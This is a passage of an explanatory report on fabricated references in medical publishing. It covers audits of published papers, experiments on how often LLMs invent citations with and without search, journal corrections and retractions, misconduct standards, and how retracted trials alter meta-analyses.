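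The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. The references in another 22 were genuine, and the journalists couldn't tell for the other 13, often because the reference was to a regional journal not published in English. If the same rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

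That extrapolation is loose because five large publishers don't represent all of scholarship, and equal samples give Sage as much influence on the result as Elsevier. Smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references, so the real figure may be higher. The journalists also stopped at 100 publications, although the software had assigned some risk to a few hundred more.

Sixty-five in 4,000 is about one publication in 62, roughly seven times the Lancet audit's rate of one paper in 458 for the same year. People looked up the references in Nature's sample, and the software did not require a PubMed ID. Part of the difference may come from subjects outside medicine, where LLM use can be heavier.

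### What the figures can be used for

The Lancet audit's total of 4,046 is far too low to measure the whole problem, but every item in it is a specific reference in an identified paper. A journal can look it up and correct it, and a guideline panel could check its own references against the list of affected papers. Zhao and colleagues have no such list for their total of 146,932. They can estimate how many invented references a large group of papers contains and compare groups, but they can't say whether a given review is affected. Nature's figure of 110,000 is for publications rather than references and covers every subject, so it can't be added to either total or used as a figure for medicine.

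Only the Lancet audit appears to have compared reviews with other papers. Zhao and colleagues report results by field, journal and team size but not by type of article. The finding that reviews are 57% more likely to be affected therefore comes from the minority of invented references that carry a PubMed ID. If the same gap applied to Nature's rate, and one paper in eight were a review, about one review in 40 from 2025 would contain an invented reference. The Lancet audit's own figures imply about one in 190 for early 2026. The higher estimate assumes that Nature's rate holds for medicine and that the gap between reviews and other papers is the same for invented references without an ID, and nobody has tested either assumption.

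### Few per paper, in most kinds of journal

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones, which makes it harder for a guideline panel to protect itself. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which under 10% of references are unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. A reader of an affected review will usually see a long list of real studies with one or a few invented ones among them.

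The lightly affected papers may contain only part of the total. At 0.27%, a hundred papers with 51 references each would contain about 14 invented ones. The 1.43 additional papers per hundred could contain about seven at most, if their reference lists were average in length. The rest would have to be in more heavily affected papers, or in papers with very long lists, as many reviews have. This estimate is rough because the increase in affected papers may cover a longer period than the August 2025 rate.

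A journal's prestige offers limited protection against invented references. Zhao and colleagues divided PubMed Central's journals into ten groups according to how often their papers become highly cited. The rate of invented references was markedly higher in the lowest group and markedly lower in the highest. In the eight groups between, it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend. A guideline panel can therefore lower its risk by citing only the most influential journals or by avoiding the weakest, but being more selective among the middle groups gains it little.

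A well-known author's name doesn't show that a reference is real either. In arXiv papers, when the author of an invented reference could be matched to a real person, that person had on average 69% more publications than the authors of comparable real references. If the same is true in medicine, the invented study of drug A would probably list a prominent kidney specialist as an author, and a panel member would have less reason to doubt it.

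### From preprint to journal

Peer review and editing remove few of the invented references in the papers that journals accept. Zhao and colleagues began with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, journals and conferences had published 3,992 of them, and 2,241 of those were available in PubMed Central's open access collection. The team compared each paper's preprint and published reference lists and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints remained in the published versions.

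The share of invented references that get past journals may be lower than 85%, because the calculation leaves out preprints that never reached print, and journals may have rejected some of those because of their references. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags roughly ten times as many problematic citations in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. He has a product to sell, but his claim fits the experience of Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal and said she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

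The two findings are compatible if editors who find invented references usually reject the manuscript and seldom correct it. Rejection protects that journal, but the authors can send the same manuscript to another one. Once a journal accepts a paper without noticing an invented reference, the rest of the process seems to do very little to remove it.

### Invented works in Google Scholar

Once an article citing an invented study is published, Google Scholar can create an entry for that study, labelled as a citation. Before LLMs, Google Scholar already created such entries for real works it had no copy of. But Zhao and colleagues found that references with such an entry and no matching publication have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections.

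This affects reviewers who follow citations from one paper to the next. Suppose a reviewer finds the 900-patient study in the narrative review's reference list and enters its title in Google Scholar. The search returns an entry with authors, a journal, a year and perhaps a note that two papers have cited it. There is no text to open, but that is also true of many real papers, and a busy reviewer may take the entry as proof that the study exists. Searching for newer papers that cite a real trial is safer, because an invented study has no reference list and so shouldn't turn up in the results.

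The same entries could make future audits less reliable. Under Zhao and colleagues' rules, an invented study counts as real once three papers have cited it. LLMs usually make up a new study for each request, so if three papers cite the same one, their authors probably copied it from one another. Those are the invented studies most likely to end up in a guideline, and this method would miss them.

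## Experiments with AI-written reviews and reference lists

The audits counted invented references in published papers but could not establish what had written them. In experiments, researchers ask an LLM for a review or a list of references and then look up every entry, so they know where each one came from. The results range from almost no invented references to an invented reference in nearly nine out of ten answers. They depend heavily on whether the model can search the literature while it writes, and probably on how well known the subject is.

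### How a model produces a false reference

An LLM learns from a vast amount of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, to this training, which favours likely text over accurate text.

Suppose a researcher writing the narrative review on drug A asks a chatbot with no search tool for a study of early kidney injury. The model writes the reference piece by piece, fitting each piece to the ones before it without looking anything up. It begins with a surname that often appears on kidney papers. It then writes a title like "Acute kidney injury in adults starting drug A", because papers on such subjects have similar titles. Finally, it adds a kidney journal, a recent year and a volume number in the right range.

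The same process can produce a correct reference. The details of a famous trial cited by thousands of papers occur so often in the training text that the true title is also the most likely one. But the model may not have learned the details of a study that only a handful of papers cite, in which case it fills them in from the general pattern of kidney papers and produces a reference that looks the same as a correct one.

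Identifiers are especially hard for a model to produce from memory because their digits follow almost no pattern, so it can give a paper's correct title with the wrong DOI.

Extra medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues gave 11 models seven medical tasks, not all of them about references. General-purpose models avoided hallucinations in a median of 76.6% of responses, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. Prompting the models to reason step by step usually helped. But reasoning probably helps less with references than with other medical questions, because a model can't deduce an article's page numbers the way it can deduce that a dose is too high.

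When a chatbot searches, its software sends a query to a search engine or a database such as PubMed and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. The model can then copy a real title instead of generating one. It can still choose an unsuitable study, or combine the title of one paper with the PubMed ID of another. Chatbots also don't search before every answer, so some references may still come from what the model learned in training.

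### Early tests

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews. Babker (2026) reports in *AI-assisted peer review* that the reviews contained 636 citations, and that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of the newer GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's citations were therefore real and free of substantive errors, compared with just over 60% of GPT-4's.

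*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) tested a task closer to guideline work. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the inclusion criteria from 11 systematic reviews on the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder, and compared the models' lists with the studies in the original reviews.

Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of the title, first author and year were wrong. By that definition, 34 of the 119 papers GPT-4 listed (28.6%) were hallucinated, compared with 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Bard. These figures may include some badly garbled references to real papers.

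Only 16 of the 119 papers GPT-4 listed were in the original reviews. About 69 others weren't hallucinated, but the human reviewers had not included them. GPT-4 also missed 86% of the studies the humans had found. Missing studies are the more dangerous failure for a systematic review, because nothing alerts the team when a real trial is left off the list.

### Narrow subjects

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether the rate of fabricated citations depends on how much a subject has been researched. Walters and Wilder had used topics from many disciplines, so Linardon and colleagues kept to mental health but copied the style of the earlier prompts. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six reviews, each with at least 20 citations. They requested two reviews each on major depression, binge eating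 disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. One of each pair was a general overview, and the other covered digital treatments, such as therapy apps.

The researchers searched for each citation in several databases. If they couldn't find it, they went through the journal issue where it should have been. Of 176 citations, 35 (19.9%) did not exist.

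| Disorder | Invented, general overview | Invented, digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

GPT-4o fabricated a much smaller share of its references on depression than on the other two disorders. The effect of asking a narrower question about each disorder is less clear, since it raised the fabrication rate for binge eating disorder but not for body dysmorphic disorder. This may be because the model invented papers to reach the number requested. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen have done so for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o supplied 24 references on binge eating disorder but stopped at 17 on body dysmorphic disorder, short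 of the 20 requested, and invented fewer of them.

The 176 citations came from only six answers, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. The statistical tests treated the citations as independent, but those within one answer are related. Running each prompt again could have given noticeably different percentages. The gap between depression and the other disorders is large enough to take seriously, but the 46% figure could easily be a chance result from one answer.

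In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested newer models on neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with severe brain injuries or strokes. On 10 March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics, with search switched off. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one.

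Eighty-five references (28.3%) did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek, 27% for GPT and 50% for Grok, even though the prompt included an instruction not to fabricate anything. The prompt may have made the task harder. It required exactly ten papers per topic, so the models could not give a shorter list of only real papers, and it excluded everything published before 2020, including many of the most-cited studies.

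The three models invented 15 of their 30 references on multimodal monitoring, which combines several measurements of an injured brain, but only 2 of 30 on controlling blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, a subject with several large and heavily cited trials. This fits the idea that models retain well-known literature better, but Seifi and Seyfi did not choose the topics to test it. The results for single topics are also erratic. On dangerously high pressure inside the skull, GPT invented seven of its ten references, while Grok, the worst model overall, invented none.

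Requests for one particular paper may be harder still. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o gave a fabricated reference in 5.4% of its answers, Grok 3 in 16.1% and DeepSeek-V3 in 88.2%. A model asked for ten papers on a subject can offer the ones it has learned best, but these questions usually had only one right answer. DeepSeek also invented articles for all 20 questions about unretracted papers, so the retractions didn't cause the fabrication.

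DeepSeek was the worst model in one experiment and the best in the other. Updates to the model and the use of search may explain some of this difference. Some of ChatGPT's answers to Yao and colleagues included links to relevant articles, which suggests that it could search. A fabrication rate applies to a model doing a particular task with particular settings, so it can't be assumed to hold for another task.

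Narrower questions don't always produce worse references. Linardon and colleagues describe an experiment by McGowan and colleagues in which Bard got all ten references wrong on a broad question about hallucinations in schizophrenia. On a narrower question about using language software to assess suicidal behaviour, all five of its references had wrong authors but titles that matched real papers. The experiment covered only fifteen references, and the two subjects differ in more than breadth, but the result suggests that a narrow question with a well-known literature may be easier than a broad one.

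Even so, the overall pattern is a problem for clinical guidelines, because their questions tend to be narrow. The literature on hypertension is immense, but perhaps only three papers report kidney injury in the first two weeks on drug A. If an author asks a chatbot without search for a fourth, it is more likely to make one up than it would be on a broader topic.

### Models that can search

In the most detailed 2026 test with search switched on, Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 narrative reviews on cardiology, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's, according to a summary by Yesil Science, *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026).

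Only 0.6% of these problems were pure fabrication. That is between 6 and 14 invented papers, depending on how the references were divided among the models, or less than 0.2% of all references. Seifi and Seyfi's models, writing from memory, invented 28.3% of their references. The two experiments used different models, subjects and prompts, so the entire difference can't be attributed to search, but a gap this large is hard to explain without it.

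In 77% of the problems, the reference had a valid PubMed ID that belonged to a different article. This mismatch shows that the ID and the rest of the reference don't belong together, but it doesn't show whether the intended paper supports the sentence that cites it. The measurement therefore doesn't establish what Yesil Science describes as a shift to real papers "cited for claims they never actually made".

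Such a mismatch could be a reference error, with a real title and the wrong number, or a fabricated reference of the kind the Lancet audit was designed to catch. Yesil Science's summary treats all the mismatches as citations of real papers. This is probably right for most of them, because a model that has search results can copy titles from them. But if even a tenth of the mismatches had invented titles, the number of fabricated references would be more than ten times higher.

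A working DOI does not guarantee that the cited paper exists. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its invented papers, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. A missing identifier is still a reason for suspicion, because in Seifi and Seyfi's test 54.1% of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 14.1% of the fully accurate ones.

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) supports the conclusion that invented papers have become uncommon. In this test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on medical questions, wholly fabricated references were relatively rare and appeared only in Claude's answers, though all three still gave wrong details. The comparison of AI chat tools with PubMed described earlier is less reassuring, because all but one of the AI tools cited at least some papers that don't exist.

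Chatbots have also become better at finding the right studies. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, answers included 39.2% of the relevant studies on average, and ChatGPT's included 63.1%. The models Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli tested had found between 0% and 13.7%. The paper suggests that the improvement may come from newer models, which reason better and are more able to act as agents, and from a prompt that explicitly asked for primary studies. The chatbots were more likely to find studies with more participants, even after the researchers allowed for publication year, citation rate and open access. A narrow clinical question may have been examined only in small studies, so search could reduce fabricated citations on such subjects and still miss much of the evidence.

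It is also unclear whether search removes the disadvantage of obscure topics. Shin and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between cardiology topics with many publications and those with few, but the P value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That is weak support for Yesil Science's conclusion that popular topics are just as prone to errors as niche ones. Very few of the errors were invented papers, so the result is little evidence on whether models still invent more papers on rare subjects.

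The remaining citation errors in models with search are therefore mostly wrong details and mismatched identifiers, with a few invented papers. Citations to real papers that don't support the claim may be a bigger problem than any of these, but these experiments didn't measure it. To do so, experts would have to read each cited paper alongside the sentence that cites it, which takes far longer than looking up a title.

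### From model output to published reviews

Topaz and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 30% to 69% of the biomedical references LLMs generate are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in published papers much lower, at 0.27% for PubMed Central papers from August 2025.

Most references in published papers presumably don't come from an LLM at all, and authors, peer reviewers and editors remove some of those that do. As a simplification, the published rate is

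$$p = s \times f \times k$$

where *s* is the share of references that an LLM supplied, *f* is the share of those that are invented, and *k* is the share of invented references that nobody removes. An experiment on raw output measures only *f*.

If *f* was 20%, roughly what Linardon and colleagues found for GPT-4o, a published rate of 0.27% means that *s* times *k* was about 1.35%. LLMs could have supplied 1.35% of all references with nobody checking them, or 13.5% with people removing nine out of ten fabricated references. The published rate would be the same in both cases, although authors would be behaving very differently.

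If search keeps *f* below 0.2%, as in Shin and colleagues' test, the published rate of invented references could not reach 0.27% even if LLMs had supplied every reference and nobody had checked any. Most of the invented references in published papers must then have come from models writing from memory, from earlier and less reliable search tools, or from something other than LLMs. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that invented references multiplied once chatbots could search. Both could be true if search made people trust chatbots more, so that many more asked them for references, including on occasions when the chatbot didn't search.

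The requests in these experiments also differ from many that researchers make. Topaz, for instance, had asked only for help polishing his commentary. An author who requests a reading list at least expects to check it, but one who requests better English may not notice that the reference list has changed. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

### Physicians reading false abstracts

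In Yao and colleagues' test, Grok 3 fabricated articles and described their contents in detail. A doctor who receives a plausible description of a study may have only the text to judge it by.

A study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research tested how well acute care physicians do this. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study surveyed 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each physician rated four abstracts written by GPT-5 in its Thinking mode, for a total of 80 ratings. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

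The physicians said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). This made them 1.35 times as likely to say they would act on an accurate abstract as on a false one (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.85). The interval is wide enough that they may have been unable to tell the difference, or moderately good at it. A gap of 20 percentage points is too large to support Yesil's conclusion that doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones.

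The physicians rated true and false abstracts similarly. On perceived accuracy, true abstracts averaged 3.15 and false ones 2.88, a difference that could be due to chance, and the scores for structure and grammar were nearly identical. The abstracts that physicians would act on scored higher for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. Yesil takes this to mean that persuasive writing drove their decisions. Alternatively, physicians may have rated an abstract more generously because they believed its claim.

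The study included no human-written abstracts, so it can't show that AI writing made false claims more convincing. Other research suggests doctors would struggle to recognise AI-written abstracts and treat them as a warning. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read human and AI versions of abstracts for the same 15 studies and recognised the AI versions only 49.3% of the time.

A randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* offers firmer evidence that false AI text can affect clinical judgement. In the trial, 44 physicians received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

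The German physicians were answering a survey and may treat patients differently from how they said they would. They were also judging claims in an abstract and had no chance to discover that the paper didn't exist.

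## Published papers with invented references and what their journals did

Journalists, librarians and the Lancet audit have identified several published papers with many invented references. Very few are known to be medical reviews, so they can't confirm that invented studies get from reviews into guidelines. The cases are more useful for learning how authors come to publish such references, who notices them and how journals respond.

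### Two examples from the Lancet audit

In 2025, an open-access cancer journal published a paper on techniques for connecting the ureters, which carry urine from the kidneys, to a piece of bowel after bladder removal. The audit later checked 30 references in the paper, and its software found that 18 did not exist. According to CIDRAP, each invented reference fit the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and had a date of 2023 or 2024.

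CIDRAP doesn't name the paper, but *Comparative analysis of ureteroileal anastomotic stricture rates* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) closely fits the description. It compares two of these techniques in 46 patients. If they are the same paper, CIDRAP's example is an original study, not a review.

In 11 of its 33 references, the DOI contains a year at least three years earlier than the stated date, a mismatch visible without looking anything up. One reference dated 2023 has a DOI containing 2006. Some of these may be real older papers cited with the wrong date rather than invented references. Another reference is titled "Defining early morbidity of radical cystectomy", but its PubMed ID belongs to a paper called "Bricker versus Wallace ureteroileal anastomosis".

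The discussion also cites "Kim et al. (2023)" for the finding that 18% of late kidney swelling came from returning cancer, but the corresponding entry in the reference list is Westerman et al. (2024). A wrong reference there wouldn't change the results for the 46 patients, but a guideline author could copy the 18% figure without using those results.

Right after describing the paper with 18 invented references, Topaz told ThePrint that some of "those citations" already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. He didn't name the reviews or say whether they used the invented studies as data or only mentioned them.

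In the audit's second example, two authors published 11 papers in one surgical journal with 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects, an average of about 1.4 per paper. An editor who saw only one of these papers could easily take it for an honest mistake, because the signs of a paper mill appear only when someone compares all 11. The number of invented references in a paper is therefore a weak guide to whether its authors committed fraud. CIDRAP doesn't say whether any of the 11 papers were reviews or whether the journal acted.

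### A request to a hospital librarian

A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two of the references in an article on mental health after bowel diversion surgery, and asked the librarian Jessica Waite for help. Waite looked up the journal issues where the two papers should have been and found different articles. She then searched for the other references and told Retraction Watch that 12 of the 14 on the list did not exist.

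The article appeared in Digestive Diseases and Sciences, a Springer Nature journal. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, by Resnik and Hosseini, describes it as a perspective piece, so it was probably closer to an opinion article than a review.

Its sole author, also a psychologist, said she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft. She had worked on the article for five years and used several tools, including AI, to refine it. Each round introduced invented sources. She deleted some and kept others to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find. She added, as context and not as an excuse, that a brain injury from a car accident affects her attention to detail.

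She then sent Retraction Watch a corrected list of 21 sources, but the journalists could verify only four. All 25 sources on a further list appeared to be real. She said that only the references had changed and that the article's claims remained the same.

Someone would still have to read the 25 real papers alongside the text to find out whether they support those claims. If a journal replaces invented references with real ones without this check, it may turn a fabricated citation into a misquoted one, which is harder to detect. In March 2026 Springer Nature said it was looking into the matter.

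### The DARU article

On 13 November 2025, DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences published an article criticising PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. The article doesn't review evidence on any treatment. Five of its 17 references do not appear to exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One lists Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky as the author of a 2019 Nature article that he never wrote. Another lists the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis as the author, but its DOI leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

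Readers soon listed the faults on PubPeer. Retraction Watch has an interest in the case because its co-founder, Ivan Oransky, sits on the board of the PubPeer Foundation, but anyone can check whether the references exist.

The journal's editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, is also the article's last author. He said that he had been blind to the submission process and that the two authors who edited the paper last had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. A chatbot that doesn't search has no record to compare a reference with.

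On 19 November, six days after publication, the journal added a note saying that the editor-in-chief knew of concerns and that action would follow as appropriate. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* reported on 4 November 2026 that the journal still hadn't updated the article. Abdollahi's two roles may have contributed to the delay. Springer Nature had called the case complex and pointed out that an outside party owns the journal.

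### Retractions and corrections

It is hard to find a clear case of a journal retracting a medical review because of invented references. The closest examples are two retraction notices from 2026 that leave either the type of article or the main reason for retraction unclear.

On 27 January Frontiers in Medicine retracted a 2025 article on using AI to tailor traditional Chinese medicine for bone and joint disease. The notice, *Retraction: Application of artificial intelligence-assisted Traditional Chinese medicine formula granules* (2026), identifies manipulated peer review and "non-existent or irrelevant citations", and states that the article's content does not adequately support its conclusions. It doesn't specify whether the article was a review or how many citations were invented.

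The other notice, *Retraction: Relational accountability in AI-driven pharmaceutical practices* (2026), concerns an ethics paper about AI in pharmacy. Its author used generative AI to find and understand sources but did not adequately check them or declare the AI use. Here too the journal found evidence of manipulated peer review. Either journal might have issued a correction if the references had been the only problem.

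Invented references alone can be enough for a retraction. In May 2026, an education journal published an editorial on academic freedom by its own editors. At least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or author names. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details, found that their answers did not resolve the concerns, and retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's page of recent reports, *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

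An article by the editor-in-chief of Biology of Sport, on the ages of football players, cited 16 sources that do not exist. The editor denied using AI, and the journal said it would correct the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. PLOS ONE, by contrast, retracted a study in which 18 of 76 citations were hallucinated, an example that Resnik and Hosseini mention.

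### The 98.4% without publisher action

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit, a figure that Columbia Nursing also gives. That leaves about 45 papers with a retraction, correction or other notice, and some of those notices may have been for unrelated reasons.

Publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the papers, but in most cases there is no sign that anyone had told them about the invented references. Judging by the audit's yearly rates, about three quarters of the papers were also very new, published in 2025 or the first weeks of 2026. Journals are slow even after a complaint. Among papers that drew comments on PubPeer and that journals later retracted, the median gap between the first comment and the retraction was ten months. This median excludes papers that journals never retracted.

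So the 98.4% mainly reflects how rarely anyone checks references after publication. A journal can also know about the problem within a week and leave the paper in place for a year, as the DARU article shows.

The publicised cases also have unusually many fabricated references. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. A paper with 12 or 18 attracts attention because several lookups fail in a row. A reader who can't find one reference may reasonably suspect a typing error or an obscure journal, and may never report it.

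### Correction or retraction

Bauchner and Rivara would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, while Topaz and Resnik would decide based on what the reference supports. Publishers' own policies are less strict than Bauchner and Rivara's position. A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Retraction Watch that, before publication, the publisher returns a manuscript with concerning references to its authors, and usually rejects it if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously affect the manuscript's integrity.

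The case for retracting every affected paper is that an invented reference casts doubt on everything else in it. The authors can't have read the source, so a reader may reasonably wonder what else they didn't check. The study by Ren and colleagues gives this worry some support, because one of its tables lists two patients out of 18 as 1.1% instead of 11.1%. Retracting every affected paper would also be a simple rule to apply.

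But retraction would also withdraw sound results. A trial with hundreds of patients doesn't become wrong because its introduction cites an invented survey. Papers that seriously misquote a real source are far more common and also mislead readers, yet journals don't retract all of them. Correction is more sensible when the authors can show their data and the invented reference supports only background text.

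An editor who judges an invented reference by its role in the paper may overlook its effect on a guideline. Suppose the narrative review on drug A concludes that the drug works well and cites the invented 900-patient study only in a paragraph on side effects. The reference is incidental to the review's conclusion, so an editor following Topaz would issue a correction. But the guideline panel copied the figure of one patient in ten with kidney injury from that paragraph. The correction helps the panel only if the journal withdraws the figure along with the reference and announces the change. Resnik and Hosseini warn that some journals alter published articles without notice, and a panel that had already cited the old version would have no reason to check it again.

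### Carelessness, recklessness and fraud

A journal can correct or retract a paper without deciding whether anyone committed misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals or publishers, determine whether it occurred.

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error. To prove misconduct, an institution must show that the person departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A researcher who invents a study to support a claim acts intentionally. In 2024, the US Public Health Service defined recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

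Resnik and Hosseini used to think that hallucinated citations did not amount to misconduct. They now argue that some could, if the citations function as data. In most papers they don't, because authors cite earlier work to give background or credit. In a review, however, the cited studies are the evidence. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a systematic review that reports a drug reaction in five of 100 articles, but those five articles don't exist. Its author would have fabricated data. If an LLM supplied the articles and the author never checked them, the fabrication would be reckless, because LLMs are well known to invent references.

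They anticipate the objection that this stretches a definition written long before LLMs, and reply that it applies an existing rule to a new situation. The argument is convincing for systematic reviews, where each included study counts towards the result. It is harder to apply to a narrative review, which may cite one study as its main evidence and another only in passing. Recklessness is also difficult to prove, and institutions have rarely found misconduct on that basis alone.

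The explanations in the published cases would lead to different judgements. Topaz checked his commentary and missed one invented reference, which is an ordinary mistake. The DARU authors checked theirs with an unsuitable tool, which looks more like carelessness than indifference. The bowel surgery author knew that AI tools invent references and kept some AI-generated ones in her draft to verify later. If her account is right, she took a known risk and then sent the wrong file. Although 12 of her article's 14 references did not exist, it would probably still fall outside Resnik and Hosseini's definition, since references in a perspective piece seldom serve as data.

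## Retracted trials in meta-analyses

Topaz did not name the systematic reviews that he said had repeated invented references, so nobody else can check what those references changed. Researchers can check the effect of retracted trials, which journals have withdrawn because of fraud, serious errors or other problems. Databases record which reviews cite a retracted trial, and many meta-analyses include the numbers from each study, so anyone can repeat the calculation without the retracted trial and see whether the result changes. This makes retracted trials the best-measured example of unreliable evidence reaching reviews and guidelines.

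### Removing one trial out of four

Suppose four trials compare drug A with a placebo. Each measures the difference in the percentage of patients who have a stroke within a year, and a negative number means fewer strokes on drug A.

| Trial | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 | 1.00 |

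Trial 4 counts four times as much as any other because its standard error is half as large. The pooled difference is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{0.25(-2) + 0.25(0) + 0.25(-1) + 1(-5)}{0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1} = \frac{-5.75}{1.75} \approx -3.3$$

The standard error of this result is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or about 0.76. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from −4.8 to −1.8. The whole interval is below zero, so the result is statistically significant, and the reviewers conclude that drug A prevents strokes.

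A journal then retracts trial 4 because its authors invented the data. The other three trials give a pooled difference of −1.0, with an interval from −3.3 to 1.3. The reviewers can no longer tell whether drug A prevents strokes, does nothing or causes a few.

Removing a sound trial can also make a result lose its significance, so the loss doesn't prove that the removed trial was misleading. If trial 4 had been sound and had found a difference of −2, the pooled result would have been −1.6, with an interval from −3.1 to −0.1, which is barely significant. Without trial 4, the result would again be −1.0 and not significant, although the estimate would have moved by only 0.6 points.

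### 3,902 recalculated meta-analyses

The largest study of this kind is VITALITY, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) published in The BMJ as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch database and examined more than 82,000 citations of them. Reviewers had pooled 312 of the trials (23%) in 4,095 meta-analyses across 847 systematic reviews.

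Sixty trained students copied out the data, working independently in two groups. The researchers then tried to reproduce each original result, and came close enough to use 3,902 of the meta-analyses. They removed the retracted trials from these and repeated the calculation.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
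| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

About four in five meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results. The typical meta-analysis included only one retracted trial, about one in six of the trials it pooled.

The results of small meta-analyses changed direction more often, with odds 2.63 times as high for 10 studies as for 20 or more (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 5.38). Each trial carries more weight in a smaller meta-analysis, so one of four equally precise trials supplies 25% of the pooled result, while one of 20 supplies 5%. Results on harms changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which Xu and colleagues attribute to harms being rarer and reported in fewer studies.

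It is harder to say how much of the change came from false data. In a reply in The BMJ's *All rapid responses*, a researcher who has flagged about 1,000 problematic papers in women's health argues that a 16% change in significance might be expected from having fewer trials. He finds the changes in direction and size much more worrying. But removing a trial with genuine data can also change the direction of a result that was close to zero.

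Xu and colleagues' breakdown partly supports this doubt. About three quarters of the meta-analyses included trials that journals had retracted over problems with the data. Direction changed in 8.5% of these and significance in 15.7%, almost the same as in the whole set, so the remaining quarter can't have been very different. The paper's figures for that quarter exactly match its figures for benefits, including the confidence intervals, which looks like a copying error. Journals also don't always state every reason for a retraction, so some of the other trials may have contained false data too. Xu and colleagues did not run a better test, which would be to remove a random unretracted trial from each meta-analysis and count how often the result changed.

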